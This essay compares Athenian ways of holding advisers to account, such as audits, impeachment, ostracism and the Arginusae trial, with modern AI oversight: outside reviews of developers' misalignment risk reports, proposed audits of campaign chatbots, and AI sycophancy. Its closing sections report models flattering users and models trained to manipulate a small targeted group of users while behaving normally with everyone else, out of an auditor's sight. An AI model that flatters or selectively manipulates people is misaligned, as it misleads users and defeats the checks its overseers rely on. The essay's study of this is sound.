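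The hardest part of a review is keeping the reviewers independent. If they ask the AI system that advised on the proposal to summarise the file, they will be relying on the adviser they are supposed to check. A rival system may not be independent either. Reviewers should read the original documents and hear from someone who opposed the proposal before they consult any AI.

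## Auditing, impeaching and removing advisers

Athenians could indict a speaker for an unlawful proposal only if he had moved the decree in his own name. Athens also audited every official at the end of his term, impeached people for grave offences and, in the fifth century, sometimes used ostracism to exile a man for ten years without accusing him of anything. Of these procedures, only the audit was automatic, and it did not cover advice.

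### How the audit worked

The audit (*euthyna*) began with an official's financial accounts. At the end of his term, he handed them to ten auditors, whom the Athenians chose by lot along with ten assistants. Even an official who had neither received nor spent public money had to say so in writing, as Aeschines told the jury at Ctesiphon's trial. The auditors then took the official before a popular court, where a herald asked who wished to accuse him. If the jurors convicted him of embezzlement, Aristotle writes, he had to pay ten times the sum he had taken.

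For three days after the hearing, any citizen could take a complaint about anything else to an examiner, one of ten whom the Council chose by lot from its own members. The complaint, written on a whitened tablet, gave the citizen's name, the official's name, the offence and a proposed penalty. According to Aristotle, an examiner who found merit in the complaint passed it on, and a public matter went back to a popular court.

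Until this process was over, the official could not go on a journey, transfer property, join another family by adoption or even make an offering to a god. Lane (2023) quotes the historian Jennifer Tolbert Roberts on these restrictions in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*. A guilty official therefore had little chance to hide his money or leave before anyone had checked his accounts. The penalties ranged from fines to exile and death.

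Lane argues that such an audit also protects officials, because they can answer accusations in a fixed forum instead of in the press. She imagines applying it to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. One tenant, who said residents had been trying to hold the council to account, recalled that they were accused of "barraging the council with emails". The minister in charge of building regulations had not answered a follow-up letter from a parliamentary group. In a yearly audit, residents could have questioned each official by name, and a court could have dealt with those who had no answer. This would have made it much harder for officials to stay silent, though it would not have proved in advance that the building was dangerous.

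### What the audit missed

An audit examined what a man had done in a public post. Demosthenes had to account for the ten talents he received to repair a wall, but no auditor asked him to justify persuading the city to fight Philip. Aeschines' hopeful report about Philip came up at an audit only because he had served as an envoy, and he would not have been audited for saying the same things as a private citizen.

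The Thirty, the oligarchs who took over Athens in 404, may have exploited a similar gap on a larger scale. Their formal task was to draft laws. In *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond*, Lane (2019) suggests that they avoided taking regular offices themselves, perhaps because officeholders were expected to undergo an audit. This is only a hypothesis, inferred from a lack of evidence that they held any. After their fall, the settlement that ended the civil war protected them only if they submitted to an audit.

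### How impeachment worked

Any citizen could denounce a man to the Council or the Assembly under the impeachment procedure (*eisangelia*), even a speaker who held no office, and did not have to wait for the end of a term. At its principal meeting in each of the ten parts of the year, the Assembly set aside time for impeachments and voted on whether the officials were doing their jobs well. The Council could impose only a small fine, so serious cases went to a popular court or, until about the 360s, sometimes to the Assembly. Historians disagree about who tried the earliest cases. Carawan explains that P. J. Rhodes thinks the Areopagus controlled them at first, whereas Hansen thinks the people did.

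Impeachment could be used against speakers whom the audit did not cover, but only if somebody could accuse them of corruption or treason, because the law on bribed speakers did not apply to bad advice given honestly.

For a long time, a prosecutor who lost an impeachment faced no penalty. The Athenians later extended the one-fifth rule to impeachments, apparently because people had been bringing them too lightly.

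### The fine on Pericles

In the summer of 430, the second year of the war with Sparta, the Spartans were burning farms in Attica while plague killed people crowded inside the walls of Athens. Pericles had persuaded the Athenians to go to war, abandon the countryside and rely on their navy. They now sent envoys to Sparta to ask for peace, and when that failed they blamed him.

Pericles, who was then a general, called a meeting and defended his strategy. Thucydides reports that Pericles won the argument. The Athenians sent no more envoys and put more effort into the war, but they stayed angry until they fined him. Soon afterwards they elected him general again, and he died the following year.

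The other details are uncertain. Plutarch, writing some five hundred years later, found figures for the fine ranging from 15 to 50 talents and three different names for the prosecutor. Even 15 talents was 90,000 days' pay for a craftsman earning a drachma a day. Plato says the charge was theft. The Athenians seem to have removed Pericles from his post before the trial, but historians cannot tell which procedure they used.

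If Thucydides is right, the Athenians punished Pericles while continuing to follow his advice. They fined him for theft, but Thucydides insists that he was incorruptible. The trial looks more like an outlet for people who had lost their homes and relatives. The city could at least reverse its mistake within months. It could not do so in 406, when the Assembly condemned to death the generals who had won a sea battle but failed to rescue the survivors of wrecked ships. The six who were in Athens, including Pericles' son, were executed.

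### The Harpalus affair

Harpalus, Alexander's treasurer, took a fortune from him and fled to Athens in 324. The Athenians arrested Harpalus and stored the money on the Acropolis, as Demosthenes had proposed. Harpalus said he had brought 700 talents, but officials counted about 350. Harpalus then escaped.

Demosthenes was an obvious suspect. He proposed that the Areopagus investigate, and offered to accept the death penalty if it found against him. After six months, the Areopagus published a list of names with a sum beside each, and reported that Demosthenes had taken twenty talents.

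The Areopagus did not publish its evidence. Demosthenes demanded to know who had given him the gold and where. Hypereides, a former ally who was now one of ten prosecutors elected by the Assembly, mocked him for asking. The prosecutors told the jury to trust the Areopagus's findings. Early in 323 a court of 1,500 convicted Demosthenes and fined him fifty talents, though the law allowed a fine of ten times the bribe, which would have been 200. He could not pay, so he went to prison, then escaped into exile.

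This case began with a report from the Areopagus rather than a citizen's denunciation, so it was not strictly an impeachment, but it dealt with the same offence. Unlike in Aeschines' trial, the Areopagus had investigated beforehand and the city had chosen the prosecutors, so the case did not depend on a volunteer with a grudge. But the jurors could not check the investigation.

Historians still disagree about whether Demosthenes was guilty. According to Hypereides, Demosthenes at one point admitted taking the money and said he had advanced it to the festival fund. But the travel writer Pausanias reports that one of Alexander's officers later captured Harpalus's steward and learned from him the names of everyone who had taken a bribe. The officer sent the names to Athens, and Demosthenes was not among them, although the officer disliked him.

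Alexander died a few months after the trial, and Athens prepared to revolt against Macedon. The Assembly recalled Demosthenes and covered his fine by paying him fifty talents to decorate an altar. It wanted its best anti-Macedonian speaker back, whether or not he had taken Harpalus's gold.

### Did the threat of trial improve conduct?

These trials were common by modern standards. Lane reports a claim that the Athenians called their leaders to account more than any other group in history. Hansen estimates that about one general in five was impeached at some point in his career, though the figure is rough because the surviving evidence is uneven.

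Demosthenes did not think the trials had improved the generals. In his first speech against Philip, he complained that every general in Athens was tried for his life two or three times, but that none dared to risk death in battle even once. He probably exaggerated, since he was trying to shame his audience into fighting.

Thucydides describes a case in which fear of trial may have led to the loss of an Athenian army. In 424 three generals made peace in Sicily and came home. The Athenians exiled two of them and fined the third, Eurymedon, believing that they could have conquered the island but had taken bribes to leave. Eleven years later, when the second expedition to Sicily was failing, Nicias refused to withdraw, and the delay helped to destroy the expedition. He said that the soldiers now complaining about the danger would go home and accuse their generals of taking bribes, and that he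 would rather die at the hands of the enemy than by an unjust verdict.

Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Nicias also had informants in Syracuse and believed the city was running out of money. Eurymedon, another of the generals, wanted to withdraw even though he had once been fined for leaving Sicily. Still, Nicias's reasoning shows how a penalty for failure can go wrong. A general who retreats in time saves his men but can't show the jury what would have happened if he had stayed.

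It is harder to tell whether the trials kept good men out of politics, since nobody recorded who chose not to take part. Athens does not seem to have run out of candidates. According to Plutarch, it elected the fourth-century general Phocion 45 times. The danger may have put off cautious men more than corrupt ones, who stood to gain from the risk.

### Ostracism

Unlike audits and impeachments, ostracism was not even officially a punishment for something a man had done. Each winter the Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism that year. If a majority voted yes, the citizens met in the main square about two months later. Each man brought a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, on which he had scratched the name of the person he wanted to send away. There was no charge, no defence and no list of candidates.

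The vote counted only if it reached a threshold of 6,000, which most scholars take to mean 6,000 votes in all, though some think it meant 6,000 against one man. Whoever received the most votes had to leave Athens for ten years, but he kept his property and citizenship and could return to politics afterward. The Athenians recalled several exiles early to help resist the Persian invasion of 480.

Historians know of about ten men whom the Athenians ostracised, all in the fifth century. The first three had ties to the family of tyrants who had ruled Athens before the democracy. The fourth was Xanthippus, who had prosecuted Miltiades a few years earlier. According to Aristotle, he had no ties to the tyrants but seemed too powerful.

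Kirshner, in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*, takes this as a sign that the Athenians used ostracism to stop individuals from holding too much power of their own, whatever their opinions and whether or not they had abused it. They left many open critics of democracy alone but ostracised Themistocles, a democrat who had planned the victory over the Persian fleet at Salamis. They also ostracised Cimon, a general so rich that he fed his neighbours and let anyone pick fruit on his land. Pericles was at least as influential as either, but the Athenians never ostracised him. Kirshner thinks this was because Pericles' power depended on continuing to persuade the people.

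That fits the famous cases well, but it is easy to find a pattern in so few. The comments that voters scratched on some of the potsherds are more varied. Some voters called the man they voted against a traitor, and others objected that the aristocrat Megacles bred horses. Plutarch tells of an illiterate voter who asked Aristides, without recognizing him, to write "Aristides" on his potsherd. The voter was tired of hearing Aristides called "the Just". Historians doubt the story, but voters certainly had motives other than fear of excessive power. Another scholar, Sara Forsdyke, sees ostracism as largely symbolic, a reminder that the people now controlled the power to exile, which aristocrats had once used against one another.

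Organised groups could also influence the result of an ostracism. In a well near the Acropolis, archaeologists found about 190 potsherds bearing Themistocles' name, written by only fourteen people. His enemies had apparently prepared them to hand out. This may have helped voters who could not write, but it also meant that some voters received ballots with the name already chosen.

### How Hyperbolus lost the vote

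The last ostracism took place between 417 and 415, when Nicias and Alcibiades were rivals for leadership of the city. Plutarch writes that Hyperbolus, a politician whom both men despised, pressed for an ostracism, hoping that one of them would have to leave. The two secretly agreed to tell their followers to vote against Hyperbolus. He went into exile, and oligarchs murdered him on the island of Samos a few years later.

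The rule that the highest number of votes decided the matter made such a deal easy. Suppose that 6,000 men vote, and that 1,000 of the votes are scattered among minor figures:

| Name on the potsherd | Without a deal | If half of each side switches |
|---|---|---|
| Nicias | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Alcibiades | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Hyperbolus | 0 | 2,500 |
| Others | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, Hyperbolus would be ostracised even if only 35% of each leader's followers obeyed. If the rule required 6,000 votes against one man, the rivals would have needed a far larger turnout and much better discipline.

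The story of the deal may have been embellished over time. Thucydides, who lived at the time, mentions no agreement and says only that the Athenians ostracised Hyperbolus for being a scoundrel and a disgrace to the city, not because they feared his power. Plutarch knew another version in which Alcibiades made the deal with a different politician. But Hyperbolus was certainly ostracised, and a comic poet of the day remarked that potsherds were not invented for men like him. The Assembly continued to vote each year on whether to hold an ostracism but never held another.

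The result also left both rivals in Athens. Ostracizing either man might have settled their argument over Sicily before the fleet sailed in 415.

### Precautions against the worst case

Lanni and Vermeule (2013), in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, explain ostracism and several other institutions as precautions meant to rule out the worst outcomes, such as tyranny. In their account, the Athenians accepted that these precautions would also lose them some of the benefits of talented leadership. Choosing officials by lot, for example, gave up the chance of a brilliant treasurer to prevent a powerful man from filling the treasury with his friends.

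A precaution can be worth having even if it is usually unnecessary, like house insurance, so the fact that ostracism sometimes removed a harmless man is not an objection to it. Stronger objections are that a precaution can increase the danger it is meant to prevent, do too much harm in other ways, or be futile because the people who would have to enforce it have no reason to. Vermeule (2012), in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, finds warnings of these problems throughout American history, from Alexander Hamilton to the Supreme Court justices of the New Deal era.

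Lanni and Vermeule think that the lot, rotation and shared offices worked, that ostracism increased the risk of domination, and that the indictment for an unlawful proposal became futile. The career of Pericles gives some support to their criticism of ostracism, because he became more powerful once his last serious rival was removed. That rival was another Thucydides, the son of Melesias, who got Pericles' opponents to sit together in the Assembly. After the Athenians ostracised him in about 443, Pericles led the city for some fifteen years without an equal.

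But Pericles did not become a tyrant, and the Athenians were still able to fine him. Groups of conspirators overthrew the democracy in 411 and again in 404, and a vote to expel one man could hardly have stopped them. Ostracism therefore seems to have been a weak protection more than a serious danger. Lanni and Vermeule's verdict on the indictment fits the years before 403 better than the long stable period that followed.

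### Outside audits of AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the danger of a model pursuing aims its developer never intended. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

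METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, an arrangement an Athenian auditor would have found odd. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes to the review in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's access has since improved. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto what they publish, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The next month METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated AI research had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

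However, Anthropic could still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's conclusions much as the jurors in the Harpalus affair had to trust the Areopagus, though METR did at least tell readers that evidence was missing and describe what kind.

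None of these reviews covers political persuasion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its closest scenario is a misaligned model undermining decisions inside a major government, which is a different problem from a campaign using an obedient model to win votes.

More AI companies will soon have auditors. In September six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

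The published commitments do not mention political persuasion either. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", which is vague enough to include it, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* specifies only the danger that models might access computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies will also choose their own auditors, whereas in Athens men chosen by lot audited officials.

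For now, the public mostly depends on what companies report about themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Before the midterms, it also used more than 600 prompts to test whether its models searched the web when people asked about the election. These reports are useful, but like an Athenian official's accounts before an audit, they have not been independently checked.

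### What an audit of persuasion could look like

Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. Persuasion is easier to measure. An auditor could run an experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues' with the campaign's chatbot, and report how far the chatbot moved opinions and how many of its claims were false.

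Audits of political persuasion bots could follow the Athenian model. After an election, every campaign that used a bot would hand over the bot's instructions, the versions of the model it ran on and a record of its conversations. A campaign that used none would have to say so in writing. The election authority would choose an auditor by lot from an approved list, and voters would have a few weeks to submit complaints about their conversations with the bots. Campaign organisations often close soon after polling day, so the law could forbid them to dissolve or delete their records until they had passed the audit.

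This would work better for campaign bots than for general assistants, whose records contain mostly private conversations about other things. Even campaign records would reveal what individual voters think. Removing names would help, but people often identify themselves in what they write. An auditor might therefore have to study a random sample on the election authority's computers and publish only totals. Because the audit would come after the vote, its findings could be used to punish a dishonest campaign and warn voters about it next time. They could not be used to undo the result unless the law allowed a court to order a new election.

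### Limiting influence without proof of fault

A system could pass every audit and still worry people because so many voters listen to it. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks some fears about persuasive AI are exaggerated but takes this one seriously, because a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", his term for the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. He starts from research in which AI was about as persuasive as humans, so his worry is more pressing after the 2026 contests, in which AI beat professionals.

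On Kirshner's reading of ostracism, the owner of a popular assistant is partly like Pericles and partly like Cimon. Like Pericles, the owner has to keep winning people over, because users can leave if they stop finding the assistant helpful. But like Cimon, the owner may also have influence that depends on money, or on a deal to install the assistant on every new phone, which users never chose. A cap on influence would make most sense for power gained through money or such deals.

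Any cap would need a measure of influence, and market share is not enough. Suppose one company's assistant handles 60% of a country's political conversations and moves opinions by an average of 4 points in one direction. Another handles 20% and moves opinions by 12 points. Averaged over all the conversations, each shifts opinion by 2.4 points. An assistant that moved half its users to the left and half to the right by the same amount would have no net effect, however popular it was. Regulators would need to know how many political conversations each company's system has, how persuasive those conversations are and which way they lean. Companies know how many political conversations their systems have, but few publish the number.

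Someone would also have to decide where the limit lies and what happens to a company that exceeds it. Shutting down an assistant that people use for work and homework would be disproportionate. A milder rule could bar the largest assistants from recommending candidates, or make them show users a competitor's answer. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if they have done nothing wrong. They must assess their effects on elections and pay for an independent audit every year. But the Act does not limit how influential they can become, and it covers chatbots only to the extent that regulators treat them as platforms or search engines.

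A cap could easily backfire. Users might move from a large, fairly accurate assistant to a small partisan one. Two leading companies could lobby together for a definition of "excessive influence" that applied to a third company, as Nicias and Alcibiades are supposed to have turned their followers against Hyperbolus. A government that set the limit itself would be tempted to find that its critics' favourite assistant was too influential. United States courts have struck down limits on independent campaign spending, and they might also strike down a cap on political speech by AI.

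Ostracism was partly protected against misuse because it took two votes and thousands of voters, and the exile ended automatically. A cap on AI could have similar safeguards. An independent body would have to confirm the cap after a delay, and it would expire after one election unless that body renewed it. The company would keep the rest of its business, as Cimon kept his land when he was ostracized.

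## When the audience answers to nobody

At Ctesiphon's trial, Aeschines boasted to several hundred jurors that nobody who took part in Athenian public life was exempt from accounting for it. But those jurors never had to explain their verdicts, even if they convicted an innocent man, and citizens in the Assembly never had to explain their votes, even for a hopeless war.

Landauer (2019), in *Dangerous Counsel*, builds a theory of Athenian politics on this exception. The citizens judged their officials and speakers but answered to nobody themselves. In the first chapter, he quotes the historian Jennifer Tolbert Roberts, who wrote that a man "could be impeached for giving bad advice, but not for taking it". Similarly, a tyrant heard his counsellors, did as he liked and could punish them if the plan failed, while answering to no one. Landauer therefore thinks that Greek writers who compared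 the demos to a tyrant had noticed something real about giving advice in Athens, even though some of them were snobbish.

In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old juror boasts that he is as powerful as any king and that jurors are the only public authority nobody can call to account.

The comparison between the Athenian people and a tyrant has limits. A tyrant's counsellor never got a turn as tyrant, whereas an Athenian could vote one month and face an audit as an official the next. Some scholars, including Peter Euben, conclude that the citizens were accountable to one another. Landauer thinks this hides a basic tension, because a citizen might have to explain what he did as a market inspector but never had to explain a vote that helped ruin a speaker.

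### Diodotus' complaint

Diodotus, who persuaded the Athenians to spare Mytilene in 427, began his speech by complaining about how they treated advisers. In Thucydides' version, he calls the speakers "responsible advisers" and the citizens "irresponsible listeners". He says the citizens would vote more carefully if those who followed bad advice suffered as much as those who gave it. But when a plan failed, they punished the man who had proposed it and forgot that they had all agreed to it.

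Diodotus thought this made advice worse. Fear kept some people from speaking, and those who did speak were tempted to say what the crowd liked. Successful speakers hoped to win more honours that way, and unsuccessful ones hoped to catch up. In Thucydides, he says a wise city would not even think less of an adviser who had been unlucky.

He also claims that because the Athenians suspected everyone, a speaker with a good proposal "must lie in order to be believed", just as a speaker with a dangerous one must. When someone openly offered the city something good, people wondered what he was getting out of it.

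Diodotus is in an awkward position, since he has just told his listeners that good advisers lie and is about to advise them. He then says that he is not pleading for the Mytileneans and cares only about what is good for Athens. He may have meant it, but a man who pitied them and expected the crowd to distrust pity would have said the same thing.

Landauer points out in his interview with Fitch that the Athenians who voted to invade Sicily lost money, ships and lives, so Diodotus was not entirely right that the listeners escaped the consequences. But because everyone who had voted against the invasion shared these losses, no single voter had much more reason to be careful.

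It is also unclear which punishment Diodotus had in mind. A translator's note suggests the indictment for an unlawful proposal. But according to Carawan's *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, no known case of it is securely dated before 415, twelve years after this debate. Diodotus may have been thinking of trials for deceiving the people, like that of Miltiades. Or Thucydides, who was still working on his history after the war ended in 404, may have given him a complaint that fitted later politics better.

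### The battle of Arginusae

Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, gives the fullest account of the Assembly behaving as Diodotus had described. In 406 the Spartans trapped an Athenian fleet under the general Conon at Mytilene. Athens sent another fleet under eight generals, who beat the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, between Lesbos and the coast of Asia Minor. The Spartan side lost about 70 ships, and the Athenians lost 25 with nearly all their crews.

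The generals then had to choose between rescuing the men in the water and attacking the ships that still blockaded Conon at Mytilene. Diomedon wanted the whole fleet to join the rescue, while Erasinides wanted all of it to sail for Mytilene. Thrasyllus suggested splitting the fleet to do both, and the others agreed. They assigned 47 ships to the rescue under several captains, including Theramenes and Thrasybulus, both former generals. Then a storm blew up, and neither group could carry out its orders.

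The ancient accounts disagree about what angered the Athenians most. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing the Battle of Arginusae* (2018), Diodorus says the crews were reluctant to collect bodies in the high waves, and the generals faced prosecution for leaving the dead unburied. Xenophon says the generals were charged with failing to pick up the shipwrecked.

### Two meetings of the Assembly

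The Athenians removed the generals from their posts. Two of the eight stayed away from Athens, and six came home, including a son of Pericles. The Council imprisoned the six and sent the matter to the Assembly.

At the first meeting Theramenes accused the generals of abandoning the shipwrecked, although they had assigned him to the rescue. He produced a letter in which they had blamed only the storm. The generals, who had time only for short speeches, replied that if anyone was at fault, it was Theramenes and the other captains. But they said they would not falsely accuse the captains, because the storm had made a rescue impossible. Their pilots confirmed this. The generals were close to winning, and citizens were already offering to stand bail, when it became too dark to see raised hands. The Assembly postponed its decision and asked the Council to propose how to try the generals.

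The Apaturia, a festival at which families gathered, took place before the next meeting. Xenophon says that Theramenes' supporters arranged for men to shave their heads, put on mourning clothes and attend the Assembly posing as relatives of the dead. He also says they bribed a councillor, Callixeinus, to attack the generals. Both stories may be slander. About 5,000 men had been aboard the lost ships, so there must have been many real mourners. Carawan notes that one modern historian, relying on Diodorus, thinks the generals started the quarrel.

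Callixeinus drafted the Council's motion, which declared that the people had already heard both sides and should now vote, tribe by tribe, on all the generals at once. Each tribe would have one urn for "guilty" and another for "not guilty", and the penalty would be death. A survivor told the meeting that he had floated to safety on a meal tub. He said drowning men had asked him to report that the generals had left the city's bravest to die.

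Euryptolemus, a relative of the younger Pericles, and several others moved to indict Callixeinus for making an unlawful proposal, which should have stopped the motion until a court had ruled on it. Some citizens applauded, but most shouted that it was monstrous to keep the people from "doing whatever they wished". A man named Lyciscus then proposed to judge the challengers by the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the indictment. The crowd roared its approval, and the challengers withdrew it.

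Some of the presiding councillors then refused to put the motion to the vote because it was illegal. Callixeinus threatened them with the same charge, and the crowd shouted for their prosecution. All of them gave way except the philosopher Socrates, who said he would act only according to the law. He could not prevent the vote, although other ancient accounts describe him as the chairman of the meeting.

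Euryptolemus could still speak, and in Xenophon's account he argued at length for trying the generals one at a time. Both laws he suggested using carried the death penalty, so he was not asking for mercy, and he offered to have his own relative tried first. He asked the citizens what they were afraid of, since a lawful trial would leave them just as free to execute the guilty. He reminded them that they had given a day in court even to Aristarchus, an oligarch who had betrayed an Athenian fort to the enemy. He added that one of the accused generals had been on a disabled ship and had needed rescuing himself.

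The Assembly voted for his proposal. Then a citizen named Menecles objected under oath, the officials held a second vote, and this time Callixeinus' motion won. Xenophon does not explain why so many people changed their minds. The Assembly condemned all eight generals, and the city executed the six it had in custody, including Diomedon, who had wanted to send every ship to the rescue.

The Athenians soon regretted what they had done. They voted to bring complaints against anyone who had deceived the people, including Callixeinus. He and four others escaped before their trial, during an outbreak of political violence. He returned in 403, when the democrats recovered the city, but everybody hated him and he starved to death.

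Landauer sees this as scapegoating, and it is hard to disagree. Callixeinus was not innocent, since he had tried to have the generals killed without a proper trial and had threatened those who objected. But the citizens had heard Euryptolemus explain what was wrong with the motion and warn them that they might discover "that it is you yourselves who have sinned". Whatever Callixeinus had lied to them about, they knew they were refusing the generals a separate hearing.

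### Why the safeguards gave way

| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Preliminary debate in the Council | Callixeinus sat on the Council and wrote its motion |
| A delay between the two meetings | The accusers used it to organise, and a family festival sharpened people's grief |
| Indictment for an unlawful proposal | The challengers withdrew it to save their lives |
| Refusal by the presiding councillors | All but Socrates gave in to threats of prosecution |
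| An opposing speech and a rival motion | Euryptolemus won one vote and lost the next |

Most of these safeguards depended on the people they were supposed to restrain. The indictment would have moved the dispute to a court on another day, but only if the crowd let the challengers persist. The voting method may have made things worse, because each verdict had its own urn and a man's neighbours could probably see which one he used.

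The law was also less clear than Euryptolemus made it sound. Carawan finds it hard to say exactly which rule Callixeinus broke, because no statute expressly guaranteed every citizen a trial before a proper court. Euryptolemus appealed mainly to how earlier defendants had been treated. Carawan thinks the Athenians originally used the indictment against officials who overstepped their role, and came to see it as a protection against the people's own mistakes only after this trial. If so, many in the crowd may have been sincerely puzzled that anyone could forbid the people to decide.

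Xenophon was a critic of the democracy, and this was an extreme case, during a war and soon after a terrible loss of life. It is poor evidence of how an ordinary meeting went, but it shows what a speaker risked if he misjudged the crowd's mood.

### Why flattery pays

The safest advice for a speaker to give is usually what the audience already wants to hear. If he opposes a popular plan that he thinks will fail, he has to face an angry audience that day. If he supports it, he is in danger only if the plan does fail, people blame him for it, and a prosecutor then persuades a jury. He can reduce even that risk by letting somebody else propose the plan and speaking in favour of it.

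Telling the audience what it wants to hear is safe only while the audience goes on wanting it, as Callixeinus discovered. Some speakers also did well by being blunt. Demosthenes scolded the Assembly for years. Plutarch says that when a crowd applauded Phocion, he asked his friends whether he had said something bad without noticing. The Athenians kept electing him general. People who know that politicians flatter them may trust a blunt speaker more.

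Plato made the charge of flattery more general. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that oratory is to justice what cookery is to medicine. A doctor understands what makes a body healthy and can give reasons for a treatment, even a painful one, while a cook knows only what people enjoy. Brown explains that Socrates likewise regards ordinary oratory as a knack for pleasing crowds, which speakers pick up from experience without knowing what is good for their listeners.

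Socrates then imagines a pastry cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them that he gave them treats, while the doctor cut them, burned them and made them go hungry. The doctor can answer only that he did it for their health. Plato wrote this after an Athenian jury had sentenced the real Socrates to death.

If Plato is right, a speaker who seems to rule the crowd may be serving it, because he loses his influence as soon as he stops pleasing it. According to Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Dangerous counsel* (2021), Landauer reads Plato's dialogue as showing the limits of an orator's power. To gain complete influence over the demos, an orator would have to become like it, and by then he could hardly lead it in a new direction.

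The comparison with medicine is the weakest part of Plato's case because it assumes that somebody knows what is good for a city the way a doctor knows what is good for a patient. Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about whether a massacre would deter other allies from revolting, and no expert could have settled the question before the vote. The distinction between flatterers and experts is also little use to a listener who cannot tell them apart. Brown finds two demanding pieces of advice in Plato. Listeners should question speakers to see whether they understand the subject, and train themselves to want the truth more than anything else.

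### Voting as if somebody would ask

Abdel-Nour and Cook (2014), in *As If They Could Be Brought to Account*, accept that nobody could punish the voters, but argue that citizens learned from Athenian customs to decide as though somebody could. *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* (Equality by Lot, 2014) summarises these customs. In the Assembly, citizens could see how their neighbours voted. Jurors in the courts voted by secret ballot, but they swore an oath to the gods, and speakers told them to picture the people at home who would "ask you what your verdict was".

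In a reconstruction of their oath that Harris quotes, jurors promised to follow the laws and decrees, refuse bribes, listen impartially to both sides and vote only on the matter at issue. They called on the gods as witnesses and accepted a curse if they broke their word. Landauer argues that these pressures differed in kind from the trials that speakers faced. The Bryn Mawr reviewer thinks Landauer separates religion from politics too sharply, since the Athenians believed that the gods could hold a whole city responsible.

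The Arginusae affair suggests that Abdel-Nour and Cook's argument works better for the courts than for the Assembly. Euryptolemus reminded his listeners of the gods and of their oaths. They backed him in the first vote but not in the second. Being watched by their neighbours probably pushed them towards the majority. Still, their regret soon afterwards suggests that at least some of them felt accountable for the decision. Abdel-Nour and Cook doubt that this kind of shame would work as well in modern societies, where most citizens are strangers.

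There are good reasons not to go further and punish people for how they vote. Someone would have to decide which votes had been mistakes, and that person would have to answer to somebody else. Poor citizens, who could least afford a fine, would be the first to stay at home. A majority could also use a rule against voting wrongly to silence its opponents, as Lyciscus' threat showed. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) argues that popular unaccountability survives in modified form in modern democracies and is part of what makes them democratic.

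The case for secret voting is even stronger, because secrecy protects voters from bribery and intimidation. Landauer accepts this but sees a drawback, since voters also exercise power over other people and secrecy means they don't have to answer for it. The Athenians accepted that drawback in their courts. A democracy that also keeps votes secret has to compensate by making it safer for advisers to say unwelcome things.

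### AI systems that learn from approval

A chatbot has no career to lose, but its developer may train it in a way that rewards the same behaviour. In a common method, people compare two replies and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give replies that this model scores highly. Some companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. AI researchers call this "sycophancy", a term unrelated here to the Athenian prosecutors known as sycophants.

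In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analysed a large set of people's choices between AI replies and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply they chose.

The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon reported that the model praised absurd business ideas and encouraged dangerous decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had liked it and the company had no specific test for flattery.

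Flattery can be harder to spot when a model directs it at only some users. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users rewarded manipulative replies, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An auditor who tested such a system as an ordinary user would probably find nothing wrong.

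### What flattery does to people

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side about half the time on posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up about a quarter more convinced they were right and about a tenth less willing to make up. Yet they trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that looked only at those ratings would conclude that the flattering version was the better product.

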